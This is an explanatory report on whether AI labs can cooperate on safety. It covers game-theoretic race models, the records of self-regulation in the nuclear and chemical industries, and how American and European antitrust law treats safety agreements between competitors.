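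The last two problems make repeated play harder. Retaliation works only if a lab can recognise a defection, and a lab that punishes an honest mistake may start a spiral of distrust. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend some forgiveness, but they do not say how a lab should tell an honest mistake from cheating, and a lab that forgives too readily gives its rivals room to cheat.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on which factors people respond to. Pairs played at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was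 90% rather than 60%, but found no significant difference. In an analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's previous choice was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice.

This suggests that what a rival does may matter more than how severe the consequences of carelessness are. But the researchers looked at the effect of opponents' choices only after their original predictions had failed. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared downside, where both sides suffer.

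### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and the phrase appears in the title of a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) tested this description on the decision to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one, and so on. Two players each choose whether to start such a process. Starting one is worth 1 to the player who does so, and each process started causes expected damage of r to both players.

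If the damage from two processes adds up, the game depends only on r. At r = 1/4, both players start and both benefit. At r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, neither player would start even if the other did, because starting would harm that player more than it helped.

Conitzer then supposed that two processes are no more dangerous than one, which would be true if such processes either always ended in catastrophe or never did. With r = 3/2 this is a stag hunt. A player who expects the other to start may as well start too, since the danger is there anyway. Putting these payoffs into the trust formula gives a threshold of 1/r for any r above 1, so a player needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back at r = 3/2, but only more than one-third sure at r = 3. In the version where damage adds up, trust makes no difference for any r.

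Conitzer imagines two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if alone in the house, but each might if the other always does. He thinks they could have got into this position through habit, if the candles used to be small and harmless. AI companies might likewise expect each other to push ahead because they did so when the systems were less dangerous.

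This is compatible with the 2019 paper, in which Askell and colleagues left open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem and observed that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. But it affects which of their strategies to try. Persuading each lab that the others would hold back could be enough in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs or make sure there are more rounds.

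### More players, and the cost of a deal

A table for two labs can't show how larger groups behave. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20, who each decide whether to follow an ethical norm that requires giving something up. Everyone in a group risks losing part of what they have unless enough members follow the norm.

Suppose a group of five needs three members to follow a norm, each member who follows it gives up 10% of what they have, and everyone would lose an expected 50% if the group failed. A member gains by following the norm only if exactly two others do. Otherwise, the member loses the 10% without changing whether the group succeeds. LaCroix and Mohseni found that cooperation does best when groups are small, cooperating requires little sacrifice, and people think failure is likely to bring large losses. The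 last two conditions match the five factors well, and the first is somewhat encouraging for a field with only a few leading labs. However, the group members in their model are individuals who copy whoever is doing better, and companies may plan further ahead.

LaCroix and Mohseni are more sceptical about statements of principle, which Askell and colleagues had cited as a way to build trust. They refer to a survey that found 84 documents of ethical principles for AI, and argue that such documents have little effect because they have no enforcement mechanism. Askell and colleagues might reply that a statement can still change what labs expect of each other. That could be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, but only if the labs believe the statement.

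*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) includes the objection that labs must spend money to find partners, make a deal and check that the others are keeping it. Labs can identify partners and notice violations more easily when there are few of them, but they still have to set up and verify each deal. The payoff table can include this cost. In the original example, if cooperating costs a lab an extra 1 whatever its rival does, p must exceed 0.875 instead of 0.75. If it costs an extra 2, no level of trust is enough. Shared standards or a common inspector could spread the cost over many deals, which is one reason to prefer them to separate deals between pairs of labs.

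The same preprint warns that cooperation can increase the total expected damage if it speeds up development and nobody makes the labs pay for the added danger. The warning doesn't apply to an agreement that only keeps safety spending up. But Askell and colleagues included basic AI research among the work that labs might share, and that could hasten the arrival of the systems they were worried about.

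## Why did these authors think labs could act without governments?

Governments often deal with collective action problems among companies by passing a law and setting up a regulator to enforce it. The people who proposed cooperation between AI labs thought the labs could start sooner. They believed labs had their own reasons to cooperate, and they doubted governments were ready to take charge. They stated most of their reasons for thinking this, but a few have to be inferred from what they wrote and whom they met.

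### What the labs stood to gain

A race can go badly even for the company that wins it. Askell and colleagues describe labs cutting back on safety until winning is worth almost nothing, even counting the customers, data and staff the winner gains. The winner might even release a system it considers worse than no system at all, only because it thinks a rival's would be worse.

Askell and colleagues use the term "cooperation surplus" for what companies would gain if they all took precautions instead of none doing so. They argue that companies should be willing to pay for arrangements that make cooperation more likely. In the payoff table used earlier, each of two labs gets 10 if both take precautions and 2 if neither does, so the surplus is 8 for each. An inspection scheme that raised the chance of both taking precautions, rather than neither, by 25 percentage points would be worth up to 2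 to each lab.

A lab that wants such a scheme may still hope to rely on its rivals' contributions instead of making its own. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this free riding among the main challenges for self-regulation. Small groups may have less trouble with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that one or two members of a small group may value the result enough to contribute more than their share. It gives the example of Du Pont, which had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it gained by joining a scheme even if others did little. A leading AI lab might be in a similar position.

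Askell and colleagues also thought that the people inside companies would make a difference, because employees, managers and investors care how their products affect others. Technology workers had already shown that they cared a great deal.

In a 2018 conference talk, *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, Jade Leung of the Future of Humanity Institute made the fullest case for letting labs take the lead. She said that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all faced protests from the public and their own employees over AI products, and had responded because they stood to lose customers and staff.

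In the discussion afterwards, a questioner brought up an open letter in which Google engineers had objected to selling AI to the government. Google had since said it wouldn't, while Microsoft had said it would. Leung answered that she didn't know how optimistic to be. She said some companies plausibly cared a lot about such questions, while others didn't and could get away with it. This is a serious problem for voluntary cooperation because a single careless lab can put pressure on all the others.

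Leung assumed that companies care about profit, and her main argument was that they would want to lead even without good intentions. Biotechnology companies had lost money to blanket bans and export controls, and she thought companies could avoid such losses by doing early what a good regulator would want. Companies also need working markets and stable political systems to make money. But this need may not slow a lab down much if, as in Gan's model, the lab considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds.

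Hua and Belfield gave two reasons to think fierce competitors could cooperate. The first was that governments, campaigners and the public were paying attention to whether AI was safe and beneficial, so companies had to compete on responsibility as well as on price and performance. A company that fell short could suffer badly, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data had shown. The second was that companies can all benefit from telling each other about accidents and agreeing on safety benchmarks, and customers may trust their products more as a result. Hua and Belfield cited the Partnership on AI as an example of rivals already working together.

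Public attention works well after a scandal, but the public can only reward what it can see, and Askell and colleagues had argued that buyers can't tell how safe an AI system is before something goes wrong. Another member of Leung's audience asked why anyone should trust companies with the largest risks when they hadn't yet dealt with biased algorithms. Leung replied that companies respond only once public pressure affects their profits, and that researchers still disagreed about what counted as a fair algorithm. Safety is similarly hard to define and measure.

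Hua and Belfield cited the European Commission's proposed AI Act as evidence of official attention. Their reason for expecting companies to behave responsibly therefore depended partly on a government that was preparing to make them do so. They also conceded that some long-term proposals would require a company to give up a large amount of profit or effectively shut down. They justified those sacrifices by the extreme risks of advanced AI, which give companies a reason to accept the sacrifices but are weak evidence that companies will.

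### Doubts about regulators

Askell and colleagues thought AI regulation would be hard to get right. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and badly designed rules could discourage innovation or even make the public less safe. Officials might also react too slowly to systems that act faster than people can, such as automated trading programs, which can cause sudden crashes in financial markets. If one country imposed strict rules, AI companies could move to another, so countries might compete to attract them instead of making development safer.

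Leung made similar points more bluntly. She said that laws are written as though a technology will not change, and that officials without technical expertise tend either to restrict it early out of fear or to do too little too late. A state also has authority only within its own territory, while AI companies recruit and sell worldwide. Labs had the expertise, saw new developments first and were used to operating in many countries.

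Askell and colleagues thought that if capabilities advanced too suddenly for customers or courts to respond, industry self-regulation or international oversight might work better, because both can act before a system is released.

A safety rule for everyone who sells in a large market would be hard to escape by moving an office, which weakens the argument that companies could simply relocate. Hua and Belfield explain that European competition law already applies to any foreign company with customers in the European Union, and that European cases against technology companies led to similar investigations in South Korea, Brazil and Turkey. Askell and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that competition between countries can sometimes lead to more regulation.

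A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Leung of attacking a straw man in her talk. The commenter wrote that regulation need not consist of rigid rules. Governments can set broad principles and leave the details to experts, let companies choose their own methods as long as they show that they have taken suitable precautions, or make senior managers legally responsible. The commenter cited Britain's nuclear regulator as a good example.

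Requiring companies to demonstrate safety is a good answer to the complaint that laws go out of date, because the requirement doesn't need rewriting with every new system. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint that regulators lack expertise, because somebody has to judge whether a company's demonstration is sound. Askell and colleagues thought that in 2019 neither regulators nor companies could measure safety well. If companies can't measure it, that is also a reason to doubt their self-regulation.

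Leung found it harder to answer the objection that labs are not democratic. She said one might accept less democracy in exchange for better-designed rules that arrived sooner, but admitted she didn't know how the public could hold labs to account if they went in a bad direction.

### A few labs whose people met

Persuading a few companies is easier than persuading a whole industry. Leung thought that a "handful" of labs were very important and many other companies were not. One could try to win over the labs' founders individually, and a few had already spoken publicly about the risks.

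Her estimate depended on which labs one expected to succeed. A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found 72 active projects aiming at AGI. Companies ran 45 of them and governments ran three. This supports the decision to concentrate on companies, but it also means that a pact among the leaders would leave out many developers. The leaders could also change. In 2021, for example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

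Researchers and lab staff also knew one another, which probably made cooperation seem more realistic, although this is an inference. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, reports on a meeting that the non-profit Foresight Institute held in San Francisco in June 2019. OpenAI published its summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues three weeks later. The list of 53 participants at the meeting includes three people from DeepMind and one each from OpenAI and Google Brain. Leung and Belfield also attended, as did people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Nobody on the list gave a government affiliation.

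Contacts like these help only if the people involved can influence what their companies do. Leung said she had been quite sceptical that technical researchers could change company strategy. An engineer may agree with a rival's engineer that both labs should test more, but executives usually decide when to release a product.

At the same meeting, Brian Tse of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI led a session on working with China to reduce AI risks. He suggested that developers could keep cooperating even when relations between their governments were bad, because AI researchers around the world share practices and values. He also thought that technical exchanges about reducing risk would be much less politically controversial.

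Tse did not think developers were independent of their governments. He cited a letter from China's president, Xi Jinping, as part of his evidence that China was willing to cooperate. He also listed American measures that could hinder cooperation, including closer screening of foreign investment and of Chinese academic exchanges. He wrote that even well-meant technical exchange might lead to uses that harmed another country's security. Governments could therefore end cooperation even if they hadn't helped to start it.

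Some people may also have feared that involving governments would make AI more military or political, though the documents support this only indirectly. Neither Askell and colleagues nor Leung argued that governments would militarise AI, but Askell and colleagues warned that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development could be self-fulfilling. They also asked how a race led by governments would differ from one between companies, but did not answer the question. The Google engineers had objected to having the government as a customer, and anyone who shared their view might have hesitated to put the same government in charge of AI development.

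### How much they left to governments

None of these authors thought labs could do everything themselves. Leung said companies needed to lead but were not enough on their own. She pointed out that they can't pass laws and that monitoring often needs an independent organisation. She wanted the public involved and the labs accountable to it.

One of her examples was companies that make DNA to order, which had begun to check whether customers might want it for harmful purposes. She said these checks became government policy a couple of years after most of the American companies had adopted them. In her account, companies can work out a practice quickly and the state can adopt it once it catches up.

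Askell and colleagues gave governments several roles. They included legal penalties among the incentives that could improve safety, and said that governments needed to be able to oversee safety-critical AI systems. Where no regulation yet required good practice, companies would have to show one another that they were following it. They also mentioned "regulatory markets", an idea Hadfield had worked on with Jack Clark, in which private regulators compete for business but need a government licence.

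Their example of facial recognition shows why voluntary action might not be enough. A company may want to stop people from using its system to invade privacy or suppress political speech. But if nobody can hold the company liable for such misuse, the safeguards may cost it more than they bring in. Microsoft had asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing these risks. A rule like this helps a careful company because its competitors have to pay for safeguards too.

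Askell and colleagues ended by asking, among other open questions, what role governments, legal institutions and standards bodies should play in solving collective action problems between companies, especially companies in different countries. They were therefore arguing that labs could start without governments, and they left open how far labs could get.

### Evidence from nuclear power

Askell and colleagues compared two attempts at industry self-regulation in the United States. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice among their operators. The chemical industry had a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues reported that INPO was generally considered more successful, and suggested that this might be because it had an agreement with a government regulator,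 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

Plant operators who ignored INPO's advice risked action by the commission. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox rely on Joseph Rees's assessment of INPO. Rees studied it in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that INPO had fewer companies to deal with than Responsible Care, and that government regulation had reduced the economic competition between them. The sanctions may therefore explain only part of the difference between the two programs. AI labs are few, as nuclear companies were, but they compete much harder than companies in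 a regulated industry.

The effect of a programme like INPO is also hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in industries with few companies, nearly all of them usually join at about the same time, which leaves researchers with no similar companies outside the programme for comparison. A safety agreement that included every leading AI lab would be hard to evaluate for the same reason.

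### Evidence from the chemical industry

Researchers can measure the effects of Responsible Care better, because many chemical companies never joined it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association set up the programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones.

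Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which functions companies had to perform but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so.

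King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, King and Lenox found no statistically significant effect from the programme. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before.

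Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that the first study's test for lasting differences relied on the few plants whose membership had changed, and on figures for changes in output that plants had reported inconsistently. A plant whose production fell by 20%, for example, might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

A simple comparison could also make the programme look less effective than it was, if companies that found it hard to cut pollution were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for influences on a company's decision to join that did not directly affect the plant they were studying. For example, pressure from local regulators on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme too, although nothing else had changed there. If plants like this become cleaner or dirtier, the programme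 is a likely cause. The method assumes that improving one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to improve the company's others.

In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership did not on average reduce pollution per employee. In several analyses it raised air pollution per employee by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, membership raised total pollution, again weighted for toxicity, by 15.9%. The average plant was reducing its pollution by 4% a year.

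Both studies found that Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner. Their findings differ on whether it made them dirtier, and the study with the better method suggests that it did. King and Lenox propose that membership may have protected companies from criticism and so weakened their reason to improve. But both studies cover the period before 2002, when Responsible Care began to require outside certification that members were following the codes. The results are therefore weak evidence about a programme with independent inspectors.

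These findings weaken the argument from public attention. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes appeared only in industries that people distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Public pressure can therefore persuade companies to adopt a code, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that this pressure may not be enough to make them follow it.

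King and Lenox suggest one reason why pressure fell short. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, so they have a direct interest in keeping to a limit. Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which they could also improve through public relations. AI labs resemble the fishermen if the people who run them believe an accident could destroy their own companies. But if those people mainly fear bad publicity, they can satisfy the public with a code that changes little.

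King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance. A government agency could impose them, and so might independent certifiers or campaign groups that publish what they find. The companies' own association was poorly suited to the role, partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

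## When is an agreement between competitors illegal?

An agreement between competitors is illegal if it restricts competition too much. Most are legal, including many to share research costs, agree on technical standards such as a common plug, or lobby governments together. American and European courts use different tests to decide when a restriction goes too far, and they differ on whether safety can count in an agreement's favour.

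### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 declares "every" contract in restraint of trade illegal. Read literally, this would outlaw ordinary business, since any contract restrains somebody. For example, a lab that promises its spare chips to one customer can't sell them to another. The U.S. Supreme Court has conceded that Section 1 "cannot mean what it says", and courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints.

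A violation of Section 1 also requires an agreement. A lab that delays a model on its own initiative hasn't made one, even if it hopes others will follow, and neither have others that follow for their own reasons. But courts can infer an agreement from meetings, messages and behaviour that would make no sense for a company acting alone, so labs can break the law without a written agreement.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without studying the industry. The usual examples are fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up customers or territories. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output the same way, because a smaller supply pushes prices up. Whoever sues has to prove only that the competitors made the agreement. The competitors can't defend it by showing that their prices were fair.

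Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, courts look at an agreement's actual effects. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition, which usually means showing that the companies have power over the market. The companies must then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product or lower costs. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit.

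Some cases fall in between. If an agreement looks harmful on its face, a court may ask the companies for their justification straight away. The Department of Justice explains that if they can't establish one, the plaintiff doesn't need to offer any more evidence of harm.

Courts are more lenient towards a restriction that supports a legitimate deal. In 1711 an English court enforced a promise by the seller of a bakery not to compete with the buyer. The promise lasted for a limited time and covered only the area where the bakery had traded. Without it, few people would have paid much for the business, since the seller could have opened another one next door. Lawyers call this kind of restriction "ancillary", and they call a restriction "naked" if it serves no wider project. Two labs that build a safety test together might need to promise not to leak each other's data. A promise to stop releasing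 models would be much harder to justify as necessary to the project.

### Who can sue, and for how much

The Department of Justice can bring criminal or civil cases under Section 1. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring civil cases over the same conduct. A company convicted of a crime faces a fine of up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. An individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for plain cartel conduct, such as price fixing.

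Private lawsuits can cost a company more than government ones. A customer or competitor who proves an injury to its business recovers three times its loss, plus legal costs. If an agreement among three labs cost their customers $200 million, the customers could claim $600 million. They could collect all of it from one lab, which would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the other two contribute.

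No federal agency can waive these private claims. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, published in the autumn of 2026, warns that private litigants might try to punish AI companies for safety measures even if regulators accept them. By then, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a lawsuit had already accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress.

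### The engineers who banned price bidding

The Supreme Court's main ruling on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). About 12,000 of the society's 69,000 members were consulting engineers. Consulting engineers designed bridges, office buildings, airports and factories, and together earned well over $2 billion a year in fees.

In 1964 the society adopted a code of ethics that forbade members to compete on price, though the society didn't set fees itself. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation, and only then could the two discuss a fee. If they failed to agree, the client could start again with another engineer, but could never compare two offers. If a client insisted on seeing a price first, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind, and withdraw if that failed.

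The government sued in 1972. The society replied that price competition was dangerous because engineers on low fees would be tempted to cut some of the extensive testing and calculation that good design requires. This, it argued, could make a building unsafe or more expensive than it should be.

The trial judge made no finding on whether competition had ever led to unsafe work, because he thought the answer could not affect the case. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether he should have looked at the evidence before ruling, and held that he didn't need to.

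Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not let companies defend an agreement with any reasonable argument. A judge may consider only how the agreement affects competition. The society defended its ban on safety grounds, but the ban could keep engineers careful only by keeping fees from falling, so the society had more or less admitted that it was holding up prices.

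Stevens also refused to discuss whether less competition might be better for the public, and called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He reasoned that Congress had assumed competition improves "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as price. There might be exceptions, but judges were not supposed to look for them.

Stevens also rejected the defense that engineers' mistakes can kill people. Faulty cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can too, and he thought that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that believes competition doesn't suit it can ask Congress for an exemption. Congress had already granted some, for example to farmers' cooperatives and insurers.

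The society also argued that its rule affected only the timing of competition, because clients could still bargain once they had chosen an engineer. Stevens answered that bargaining with one seller is not the same as having several sellers compete.

All eight justices who took part found that the society had broken the law. Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, was less sure about the reasoning and didn't want to decide whether the rule of reason could ever take account of other benefits when a profession regulates itself. He thought the ban was far too broad either way, because it stopped clients from consulting several engineers at once even after giving them all full details of the project. Chief Justice Warren Burger objected only to the remedy, which forbade the society to call competitive bidding unethical.

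### What the ruling leaves open

Under the ruling, competitors cannot admit that they have limited competition and defend themselves by arguing that the public is safer as a result. The Supreme Court has since repeated the point. In 2021, for example, it unanimously rejected the argument that the test should be relaxed for American college sports because their restrictions served social purposes.

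The ruling still allows each company to be careful on its own. Stevens wrote that a single engineer may decline to discuss price until he understands the job, and that a single client may prefer quality to a low fee. The federal government was such a client, since Congress had told it to choose engineers in much the way the society recommended. But the society could not impose that choice on every other client in the country.

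A code of ethics can also be lawful if it helps competition to work. Stevens accepted that such a code could address deceptively low bids, and the society could ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule against them. In a footnote, he added that courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to a product's safety, as long as they did not harm competition and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public or avoiding liability. His example is of limited use to rival labs because it involved a maker of hair products and its distributors rather than a group of competitors.

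AI labs therefore have to explain how an agreement would benefit competition. Askell and colleagues argued that buyers can't tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one. If labs agreed to run the same tests and publish the results, buyers could compare their systems, and each lab would have to compete on safety as well as price. A court could weigh that benefit under the rule of reason. If the labs argued instead that they had agreed to compete less because competition made them careless, they would be in the engineers' position. Some agreements could fit either description, so their legality depends largely on what the labs promise each other.

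Specialists disagree about how much room this leaves. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (November 2026), antitrust experts considered how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout of new capabilities. One thought that the engineers' case arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway. Another thought that the rule of reason could handle the legitimate cooperation needed, but warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

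### The European prohibition

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has four elements, and an authority must establish all of them:

- The parties are "undertakings", which means anyone who carries on an economic activity. A non-profit lab that sells access to its models would count.
- They coordinate their behaviour through an agreement, a decision of an association, or a "concerted practice".
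- The coordination may affect trade between member states.
- Its object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition within the Union.

The effects on trade and competition must also be more than trivial, but leading AI labs could rarely claim that theirs were.

The second element is very broad. An agreement need not be written or binding. Competitors engage in a concerted practice if they knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competing, even without reaching an agreement. In 2001, Dutch mobile phone operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, still relies on this breadth. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the acting head of its competition department stressed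 in March 2026 that it could pursue companies over pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement.

Some agreements, called restrictions by object, are so harmful by nature that the Commission doesn't have to prove their effects. Courts identify them by looking at an agreement's content, aims, and economic and legal context. Price fixing and market sharing are the standard examples. Article 101(1) also lists limits on production, technical development and investment as examples of what it prohibits, which poses a problem for labs that want to agree to develop AI more slowly. In 2021 the Commission fined a group of German carmakers for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

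For other agreements, the Commission has to show a restriction by effect. It compares the market with how it would probably have looked without the agreement, much as an American court does at the start of a rule-of-reason analysis.

### The European exemption

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable to achieving that benefit. The agreement must not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The companies must prove that the agreement meets all four conditions.

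Under EU law, even a restriction by object can in principle qualify for an exemption, but companies seldom obtain one. An American court, by contrast, won't hear a justification for an agreement that is illegal per se.

An older Commission decision on washing machines shows that an agreement with a public benefit can meet the conditions. Manufacturers that sold almost all the machines in Europe had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient ones. This restricted competition by taking cheaper products off the market. The Commission exempted the agreement in 1999 because buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. It also counted the benefit to society from less pollution, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and technology.

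The benefits of AI safety are harder to put in these terms. Nobody can measure a six-month delay's effect on the chance of a disaster as confidently as engineers can measure a washing machine's electricity use.

Since 2004, companies haven't been able to notify the European Commission of an agreement and wait for an exemption. They have to assess for themselves whether the agreement is legal, and may find out years later that they were wrong. The Commission exempts some categories of agreement in advance, including certain joint research, and can give informal guidance on new questions.

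### The *Wouters* route

European courts have also allowed some restrictions that serve the public interest, without requiring the parties to meet the four conditions. In 1993 the Dutch Bar banned lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. A lawyer named Wouters, who wanted to practise in partnership with the accountancy group Arthur Andersen, challenged the ban. The Court of Justice agreed in 2002 that the ban limited competition, because clients might have wanted to buy both services from one firm.

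But the Court also considered the ban's purpose. Dutch lawyers had to be independent and keep their clients' secrets, and accountants did not have the same obligations. The Court held that the Bar could reasonably think the ban necessary for the proper practice of law, and that it restricted competition no more than this required. The ban therefore fell outside Article 101(1). In 2006 the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport, after two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspensions.

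The American engineers asked for something similar and were refused, but the two systems differ less than this suggests. In December 2023, in a case about a proposed football Super League, the Court of Justice ruled that *Wouters* doesn't apply to restrictions by object. A month later it refused to let the Bulgarian bar use *Wouters* to defend minimum fees for lawyers. The engineers' ban on price bids might well have failed in Europe too.

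The bodies that have benefited from *Wouters* were running a profession or a sport. A safety code from an independent professional body for AI engineers would resemble these cases more closely than a contract between Google and OpenAI. Either would need a genuine public purpose and restrictions no wider than that purpose required.

### European penalties

The 10% limit on fines applies to worldwide turnover, so a group with sales of €100 billion could be fined up to €10 billion, even if it sells little in Europe. EU law itself imposes no prison sentences.

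Injured customers can sue for their actual loss plus interest. Hua and Belfield mention a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. The claim followed a Commission decision that imposed no fine. The parties have since settled for £200 million, so a company can pay far less than the amount claimed.

Hua and Belfield point out that a lab that complies with Article 101 must still check the separate European rules on abuse of a dominant position, mergers and state aid, wherever the lab is based.

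| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main provision | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | Article 101 |
| Agreements condemned without proof of effects | Illegal per se; no justification possible | Restriction by object; the exemption in Article 101(3) is possible but rare |
| Other agreements | Rule of reason | Restriction by effect, then Article 101(3) |
| Can safety justify a restriction? | Only through a benefit to competition | Sometimes, through Article 101(3) or *Wouters* |
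| Public penalties | Fines, and prison for individuals | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Private claims | Three times the loss | The actual loss, plus interest |

### Partial shelters in American law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to bodies that write technical standards. Courts must judge the joint work it covers under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues them over the work they disclosed can recover only the actual loss. In the earlier example, the customers' claim would fall from $600 million to $200 million.

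This would suit two labs that wanted to develop a safety test together, but it would do little for labs that wanted to limit each other's work. The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the research each participant does separately, except where the restriction is needed to protect confidential information. It also doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the joint work doesn't reasonably require.

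Companies can also ask the government about a plan before they act on it. The Department of Justice answers in business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. Both cover only the plan described and do not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, although judges may find an agency's view persuasive, according to Mondaq. Several of the Chamber of Commerce's experts favoured review letters for AI safety. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies, which would matter to a lab about to release a model.

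Competitors have more freedom when they approach the government together. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign by railway companies that wanted laws against their rivals in trucking. It held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid companies from jointly seeking a law, even one that would restrict competition. Lawyers call this protection *Noerr-Pennington* immunity, after that case and a later one. In the engineers' case, too, the government accepted that the society could keep trying to influence public policy.

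AI labs could legally join in asking Congress to limit how fast anyone may build more capable systems, but they couldn't start enforcing the limit among themselves while they waited. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to lobby for higher fees, but their joint refusal to work was illegal.

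### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

For 24 years, American companies had official advice on how to apply these tests. The FTC announced the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) as its first joint guidelines with the Department of Justice on a broad range of agreements between competitors. Felstead quotes the agencies' view that competitors sometimes need to collaborate to compete, and that consumers may get cheaper or better products sooner as a result.

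The agencies also described two "safety zones" in which they would not normally challenge a collaboration. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that one covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of any affected market. The other covered research collaborations where, according to Waste360's *A Cozy Competition*, there were three or more independently controlled research efforts. The agencies counted only efforts outside the collaboration that could do comparable work. If two of five equally capable labs joined forces, they would qualify because three would remain, but a collaboration of three would leave only two and would not qualify.

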